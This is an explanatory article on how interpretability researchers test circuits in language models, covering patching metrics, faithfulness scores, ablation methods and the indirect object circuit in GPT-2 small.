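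In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier work had proposed that the model recalls facts in its MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and compared the total effect at the last subject token and at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
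|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped words, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. The corruption method also changed which layers stood out. In a separate comparison at the last subject token, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did.

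In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on 500 indirect object prompts. They corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected both Negative Name Movers using logit difference, but only one using probability.

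The probability metric missed this harmful head because the original right name has an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring a harmful head can therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03. The average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so detection required an effect below −0.027, which would have removed nearly all the remaining probability. The head's effect was −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original right name fell to 0.0005, and the metric missed both harmful heads. Logit difference still revealed them, because a logit can keep falling after the probability is close to zero.

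Noise caused a different problem by disrupting the Name Movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After a swap they attended just as strongly to the new right name, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean output of the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers, the logit difference recovered fully after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism as well as removing the information about the names.

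"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends using logit difference as the metric and corrupting prompts by swapping words instead of adding noise. The argument for logit difference is convincing. Probabilities cannot be negative, so when corruption leaves the right answer with almost no probability, a probability metric can barely register a head that lowers it further. The evidence against noise is more tentative, and all the experiments restored clean activations in a corrupted run, whereas many circuit tests do the reverse.

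### Turning a metric into a faithfulness score

A logit difference of 3.1 for a circuit means little until one knows what the full model scores. Wang and colleagues divided one by the other to get their 87%. Many later researchers also subtract a baseline. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, define *normalised faithfulness* as

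$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the metric and the empty circuit is the model with every activation corrupted. A circuit that does no better than this baseline scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. A negative score means that the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model. In Wang and colleagues' simple ratio, by contrast, a negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

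The baseline can change the faithfulness score a good deal. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit has one of 3.10. If the corrupted model gives both names equal logits, the baseline is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.87. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer, the baseline is −3.56 and the same circuit's faithfulness is $(3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56) \approx 0.94$.

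Scores above 1 usually mean that the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, reported scores both far above and far below 1. They studied how the small model Pythia-70m handles openings that readers can parse in two ways. After "The guitarist knew the song", for example, the sentence could end or continue with "was". Their metric was the difference in probability between continuations that fit each reading.

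For openings of this kind, a circuit of 155 features (learned directions in the model's activations) had a faithfulness of 0.20. For another kind, such as "After the politician signed the bill", a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48. The second circuit's preference, measured from the baseline, is about three and a half times as strong as the model's, so it matches the model less well than a circuit that scores 1. Hanna and Mueller concluded that both circuits lacked important features and that getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features.

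Even a score of exactly 1 can be misleading. Suppose a model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and its harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components also has a logit difference of 4, so it scores 1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem in judging circuits.

### Averaging over prompts

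A test uses many prompts, so the researcher must also decide when to average. They can average the circuit's and the model's metrics across prompts and then divide, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Three invented prompts, scored with the simple ratio without a baseline, show how much the two results can differ.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
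|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2,500% |
| Average | 2.34 | 2.03 | 887% |

The ratio of the averages is $2.03/2.34 \approx 87\%$, but the average of the ratios is 887%. The third prompt inflates the average of the ratios because the model's logit difference there is only 0.02. The circuit's logit difference on that prompt is within 0.48 of the model's, closer than on either of the others. If the model's logit difference there were −0.02, the average of the ratios would be about −780%, while the ratio of the averages would remain at 87%.

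The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, but the ratio of averages weights each prompt's ratio by the model's own logit difference. Prompts on which the model has no clear preference therefore have little effect on the ratio of averages.

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of the indirect object sentences, so the logit difference is likely to be close to zero for some sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that some individual prompts had ratios of tens of thousands of percent, and that the order of averaging noticeably changed the circuit's overall score.

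The ratio of averages is the more stable summary, but it can hide large errors. If the model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 8 and 0, the ratio is still 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread across prompts and the worst cases along with the average.

### What recent papers report

Logit difference remains common, usually as part of a faithfulness score. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used logit difference for six tasks, including indirect object identification, and probability difference for four, including greater-than. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

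Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four models detect errors in simple arithmetic, using the average logit difference between answers such as "valid" and "invalid". They required a faithfulness between 99% and 101%, which excludes circuits that overshoot as well as those that fall short. They first checked accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 99% across the models, and searched for circuits only on prompts that the model had answered correctly.

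Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. One of their metrics was the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. They report normalised faithfulness, without capping values above 100%, and a second score for how much of the effect disappears when they corrupt only the circuit. They then let the model write full responses and counted the refusals.

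Two circuits, each with 10,699 edges, had faithfulness scores of 85.6% and 71.1%, based on log-odds at a single position. When the model wrote full responses to 64 harmful prompts, the first circuit preserved 88% of the gap in refusal rate between the intact and the corrupted model. The second preserved only 30%, even though it had recovered most of the log-odds.

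## Switching off the rest of the model: ablation and patching

Once they have inputs and a metric, researchers still have to separate the circuit from the rest of the model. They do this by *ablation*, which means overwriting chosen activations during a run so that they no longer carry their normal information. For the sentence about Mary and John, a simple version of the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", and store the output of every head at every position.
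2. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Whenever the run reaches a head outside the circuit, replace its output with the stored output of the same head at the same position. Let the circuit's heads compute as usual.
3. Read the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" at the last position. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and compare the average with the intact model's.

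In the second run, a circuit head in the tenth layer reads a mixture from the residual stream. Earlier circuit heads have added outputs based on Mary and John, while all other heads have added outputs based on Anna, Paul and Laura. Miller and colleagues write the result as

$$F(x) = M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a)\big), \quad a \notin C$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the clean prompt, $C$ the circuit, $a$ any activation outside it and $\tilde a$ the replacement. The "do" comes from the study of causality and means that the researcher sets the value, whatever the model would have computed.

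Any component that the researcher never overwrites effectively belongs to the circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. In early experiments, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the layers after the first together. Their 26 heads therefore depend on MLP layers that the circuit diagram leaves out.

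Miller and colleagues describe such a test by six choices the researcher makes: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute; at which token positions to substitute it; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to do so in the circuit or in the rest of the model.

### Destroying and restoring the signal

The last two choices give four possible tests.

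| Prompt the model runs on | What the researcher overwrites | Expected result if the circuit claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complement, with corrupted values | The behaviour stays |
| Clean | Circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Complement, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

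*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) states that ablating the circuit itself should bring the metric close to its value with the whole model ablated.

Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough, but restoring is the easier test to pass. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose someone claims that the neuron alone is the circuit, and the corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt and ablates everything except the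 neuron, the neuron no longer receives "Nobel" and the prediction fails, which shows that the claimed circuit is missing the head.

Researchers who search for a circuit by changing one component at a time can also miss heads if they only break components or only restore them. If the model needs both of two heads, breaking either one damages the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates.

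### Nodes, edges and paths

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes only what one of those components receives. A researcher can also ablate a complete path from input to output, but a transformer has too many paths to test them all. At each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a path can skip attention or pass through one of twelve heads, and then skip or pass through the MLP. That gives $(13 \times 2)^{12}$ paths, or almost $10^{17}$, even without separating queries, keys and values.

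Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to measure how much one head affects another directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an S-Inhibition head directly affects the query of a Name Mover, which determines where the Name Mover attends:

1. Run the model on a three-name sentence and store all activations.
2. Do the same for the clean sentence.
3. Run the clean sentence again, giving the S-Inhibition head its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its clean output. Recompute the MLP layers, and store the query that the Name Mover would now have.
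4. Run the clean sentence once more, insert only that query, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through them, so any change in the final logit difference must come from the S-Inhibition head's influence on that query. This influence can be direct or pass through MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues count as part of the direct route. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, which led them to the Name Movers, and then worked backwards through the model. Although the method is called path patching, Miller and colleagues classify it as patching an edge.

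Path patching can distinguish circuits that look alike when researchers patch whole nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two heads, A and B. In the first circuit, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching A as a node changes the output in both circuits, but patching only the direct connection from A to the output changes it only in the second.

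If a circuit consists of edges, testing it with whole nodes leaves connections in place that aren't part of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using circuits found for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The looser test kept all the outgoing edges of any component that had at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. The stricter test kept only the circuit's own edges. The circuits' apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the looser test.

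### What to write in place of an activation

A hypothetical attention head illustrates what different replacements remove. Suppose its output is two numbers. The first is 4 whenever a name should come next, and the second is 3 if that name is Mary and −3 if it is John.

| Replacement | "A name comes next" | "Mary or John" |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt, answer Mary) | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
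| Mean over prompts with both answers equally often | 4 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt with the answer John | 4 | −3 |

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

Zhang and Nanda advise against corrupting a run by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The resulting activations are also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still complete the prompt correctly with slightly less noise than the original experiments used.

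*Mean ablation* replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of reference set helps define the task. Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences should all continue with a name, so the average keeps that information and the circuit doesn't have to produce it. If the set also contained sentences that should continue with verbs or places, the average would lose much of this information, and a circuit would need more components to perform the task.

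*Resample ablation* replaces each ablated activation with the one from a single corrupted prompt, as in the three steps at the start. This preserves whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, even if it varies from pair to pair. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task in which the two prompts in a pair share a variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Resampling leaves the name intact in the rest of the model, so a circuit can pass without the part that copies it. Averaging over many pairs removes the name, so the circuit must include that part. The researchers found that resampling made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits.

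Resampling can also insert evidence for a wrong answer, like the −3 in the table. Miller and colleagues saw this in a task where the model Pythia-2.8b names an athlete's sport as football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled the whole model, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. A circuit tested by resampling therefore has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer, whereas under mean ablation it only has to work without help from the rest of the model.

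Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least damage. For a component with activation $a$, they use

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a)))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Any constant removes the information that the component carries about the particular prompt. Choosing the best one limits the additional harm from an unsuitable replacement. Li and Janson report that searching with this method gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation.

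### All positions or only some

A head can perform different functions at different positions, so Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies where each head matters. For example, the Name Movers belong to the circuit only at the last word. A test of this claim should ablate them at every other position. Many automated searches ignore position and keep or remove a component everywhere.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that can result from summing an edge's importance scores across positions. If an edge has a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another, its scores sum to zero and the search discards it. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the first error, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task twice, once letting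 positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts.

Separating positions is easy when every prompt has the same length, but in ordinary data the fifth token may be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a *schema*, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. In a prompt about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span "subject", although one is longer. To score a connection between two spans, they add up the scores of all the token-level edges between them and average over prompts. To test the finished circuit on a prompt, they translate each connection back into edges between that prompt's tokens.

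They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them to the prompts. On the greater-than task, Claude at first put all four digits of the start year into one span, and small circuits based on this schema were less faithful. When the researchers told Claude which tokens most affected the tested model's answer, it separated the last two digits from the first two, as the human schema did.

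Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Some of this advantage comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position. The method requires all prompts to have the same spans in the same order, so it does not extend to arbitrary text.

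### The indirect object circuit, scored again

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. The table shows how each study tested its results. The indirect object and docstring studies used a different method to find the circuit than to test it.

| Study | Parts of the model | Unit | Positions | What the researchers overwrote |
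|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Node | All | Circuit, with clean values |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Node | Named | Circuit, with clean values |
| Indirect object (2022) | Heads | Node | Named | Complement, with means |
| Automated search (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Edge | All | Complement, with corrupted values |
| Docstring (2023) | Heads | Node | All | Circuit, with clean values |
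| Greater-than (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Path | All | Complement, with corrupted values |
| Athletes' sports (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Path | Named | Complement, with corrupted values |

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87% in the original test, and varied the method but not the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which matches the description best, the median score was well over 100%.

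This result is surprising because ablating edges leaves less of the model intact than ablating nodes does. The extra connections it cuts must, on balance, push the model towards the wrong name. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits, cutting the extra connections lowered the score instead. A researcher therefore can't predict from the node-ablation score alone whether ablating edges will give a higher or lower score.

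Other changes moved the score too:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring token positions lowered the scores.
- Sentences in the BABA order, where the repeated name comes first, scored higher than those in the ABBA order.
- The more three-name sentences they averaged over for the mean ablation, the higher the score. The original study had used about seven per template.
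- Averaging per-prompt percentages, instead of dividing one average by the other, gave much higher scores.

The reference set's size may matter for the same reason that resampling and mean ablation give different results. The mean over a single sentence is a resampled value, and it still carries that sentence's names. As the set grows, the names average out and the replacement comes closer to a true mean.

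Even with a fixed method, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Two other circuits had similar problems. When edges were ablated, the docstring circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. It also scored low when its heads were kept active only at the named positions, which suggests that the heads matter at other positions in the prompt too. The circuit for athletes' sports also did much worse under resampling, but its designers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score does not refute their claim.

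### A model with two right answers

Miller and colleagues tested whether these disagreements would disappear if researchers knew the true circuit. They used a *compiled model*, a small transformer whose weights come from a known program. The program, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

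The model computes this in two steps. Its first MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks up to the current position. At the fifth letter, the result is $(0+1+0+1+0)/5 = 0.4$. To average over the right positions, the head needs each letter's position, which it receives through an edge directly from the input.

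Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on how it is ablated. Suppose the corrupted string is z, w, w, y, x. Resampling the edge gives the head different letters but the same positions, 1 to 5. The head uses only the positions from this edge, so the output is still 0.4 and the edge appears unnecessary. Zeroing the edge also removes the positions, so the head can no longer pick out the letters up to the current one, and the edge is necessary.

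This ambiguity had already affected a comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on this model and another compiled model, and none fully recovered the supposed true circuits. The algorithms relied on resampling or an approximation of it, but the answer key listed the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges and used an answer key based on resampling. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

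### Unreliable scores or different questions

One reading of these results is that faithfulness scores are unreliable. If reasonable methods can put the same circuit below 0% or above 100%, a score of 87% partly reflects the researchers' choice of method. With another method, Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

On the other reading, each ablation is a legitimate test of something different. Zero ablation identifies the parts that do the whole task, including working out that a name should come next. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name identifies the parts that choose the right name. Researchers studying how X-Proportion tracks positions should use zero ablation, while those who take the positions for granted can resample. Miller and colleagues lean towards this view and argue that a task is not fully defined until the researcher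 has specified the ablation.

The second reading explains the X-Proportion result well, but it doesn't justify all the variation. The researcher's claim determines some of the choices. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is made of edges, and testing at specific positions if the circuit names them. Changing the size of the reference set doesn't create a separate question either, since a small set mostly gives a poorer estimate of the same mean. If a circuit fails on many individual prompts under a fixed method, choosing a different question doesn't make it a good account of those prompts.

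Some researchers now check whether their findings hold when they change the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way to find the backup heads that take over when others fail. It scored between 0.941 and 0.974 at ranking these heads above the rest with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored only 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means.

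Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such comparisons into the CircuitKIT software library. It reports separate scores for patching the components outside the circuit with corrupted activations and for ablating them with zeros or means. Both are normalised faithfulness scores, so a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The table gives scores for indirect object circuits found with one search method in six models.

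| Model | Complement patched with corrupted values | Complement set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The circuits' patching scores are nearly equal, but their zero-ablation scores range from 0.244 to 1. The circuits are also very large. The one in Llama-3.2-1B keeps 371 of 528 components, yet setting the other 157 to zero removes about two thirds of the effect. Those components may carry information that the circuit needs and that is the same in both prompts, or the zeros may disrupt the later layers. We can't tell from these two scores which explanation is right.

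The gap was even larger for a circuit that Seth and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With corrupted activations in the rest of the model, the circuit kept 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When those activations were set to zero instead, the score was −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones.

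Which score is more useful may depend on how the circuit will be used. Seth and colleagues used importance scores from nine selection methods to decide which parts of a model to keep at full numerical precision while compressing the rest. The zero-ablation score correlated with how much accuracy survived (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the patching score did not correlate significantly (0.23). They suggest that rounding errors are more like zeroing a component than like giving it another prompt's activation. When they instead removed parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy on a question-answering test (−0.78).

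## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality: the indirect object circuit

A faithfulness score measures whether a circuit can do the task alone, whichever ablation is used. It doesn't show whether the model has other ways of doing the task, or whether every part of the circuit contributes. When Wang and colleagues published the indirect object circuit in 2022, they therefore tested it for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit met some of these criteria better than others, and many later studies have investigated why.

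### The algorithm and its 26 heads

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They assign this work to seven classes of attention heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

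| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
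| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Copies the name if the Name Movers fail |

The induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A Previous Token head has already written into the residual stream at "went" that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went" because it follows an earlier "John". The S-Inhibition heads carry the resulting signal from the second "John" to the last word, where it changes the Name Movers' queries so that they attend to "Mary" and copy her name into the prediction.

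### The evidence for each job

As Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards with path patching, they tested at each step what the newly found heads do.

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from every head to the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They called the first three heads Name Movers. Across 500 sentences, the more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). Their copy scores of over 95% support the claim that they copy names in general. For 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, the researchers reversed the sign of what each head writes and repeated the copying test. These heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the Negative Name Movers make the model less confident,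 which limits its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". "Mary" appears before "John" is repeated, so the information that selects that name probably enters through the Name Movers' queries at the last word. Path patching to those queries identified the four S-Inhibition heads. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four paths together, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

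The S-Inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" but don't attend to it, so earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching the paths into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified four such earlier heads. Two attend to the first "John", and two attend to the word after it. On repeated random tokens, the first two were among the three heads in the model that attended most to a token's previous occurrence. The other two were among the five that most strongly showed the attention pattern of an induction head.

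Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and induction heads with those heads' outputs from sentences in which the first "John" was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These early heads therefore supply the position of the repeated name and almost nothing about which name it is. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference barely changed (3.57, compared with 3.56) when the S-Inhibition outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns".

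The evidence is weaker for the early heads than for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that the Duplicate Token heads detect matching tokens, and they did not work out how an induction head's output comes to encode a position. They call three of the early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention spreads over other words too.

### Why faithfulness is not enough

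Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ run normally and every other head takes its mean value from the three-name sentences. If $M$ is the full model, the faithfulness gap is

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46, which leaves the circuit with 87% of the full model's 3.56.

Wang and colleagues use a toy model to show that a perfectly faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that do the same job and are joined by an OR operation, so the model gets the answer right if either one works. Say the logit difference is 4 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure $F(C_1) = 4$, which matches the full model exactly, but will have missed half of the mechanism.

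A researcher can tell the full model and the claimed circuit apart by removing the same part from each. If they remove $C_1$ from the full model, $C_2$ still produces a logit difference of 4. If they remove $C_1$ from the claimed circuit, nothing remains and the logit difference is 0.

### Completeness

The completeness criterion applies this idea to every possible set of heads. For each subset $K$ of the circuit, the *incompleteness score* is

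$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. A complete circuit has a small score for every $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. In the toy model, $C_1$ alone has an incompleteness score of 4 when $K = C_1$.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search for the worst cases. In each round, the search drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one whose absence made the score worst.

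The circuit did well on the random subsets and on whole classes, where all its scores were small. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One of these subsets consisted of a Negative Name Mover, an induction head and both Previous Token heads. Most of the subsets mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

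They also tested a simpler circuit, which they call naive. Its 13 heads are the Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads and Previous Token heads, plus two induction heads and two Duplicate Token heads. It leaves out the Negative and Backup Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness and size would choose it.

The 26-head circuit does better than the naive 13-head circuit on completeness, at least on the easier subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the naive circuit because it still had the backup heads. On the subsets found by greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The 26-head circuit is therefore a better account, but it doesn't meet their completeness criterion, which covers every subset.

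### Minimality

A researcher could make a circuit more complete by adding heads until it contained the whole model. The *minimality* criterion guards against this by requiring that every head $v$ in the circuit matters in at least some situation. For each head, the researcher looks for a set $K$ of other circuit heads that gives a high value of

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

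This is how much removing $v$ changes the logit difference once the heads in $K$ have been removed. Removing $K$ first is necessary because parts of the circuit can be redundant. In the toy model, removing part of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ still works. If $C_2$ is removed first ($K = C_2$), the same removal lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

Wang and colleagues list the set they used for each head. The table gives five examples and shows each change as a share of the full model's 3.56.

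| Head $v$ | Removed first ($K$) | Before removing $v$ | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction 5.5 | Other induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Negative Name Mover 10.7 | Other Negative Name Mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| S-Inhibition 8.10 | Other S-Inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Name Mover 9.6 | Other two Name Movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| Backup Name Mover 9.0 | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

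Every head reached at least 1%, but this is an easy test to pass. The researcher can choose the most favourable $K$ for each head, and the formula ignores the direction of the change. For example, head 9.6 passes because removing it raises the logit difference once the other two Name Movers are gone, the opposite of what one would expect from a head that copies the right name. The criterion can exclude heads that do nothing, but it doesn't confirm that a head does the job the researchers assigned to it.

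### A prediction about new sentences

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict where GPT-2 small would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. They added a short sentence that repeats Mary's name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives her something. As a control, they added the same sentences with John's name instead, so that his name appeared three times.

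| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence does not by itself hurt the model's performance. The model fails much more often only when the added sentence repeats the correct name, as the researchers predicted.

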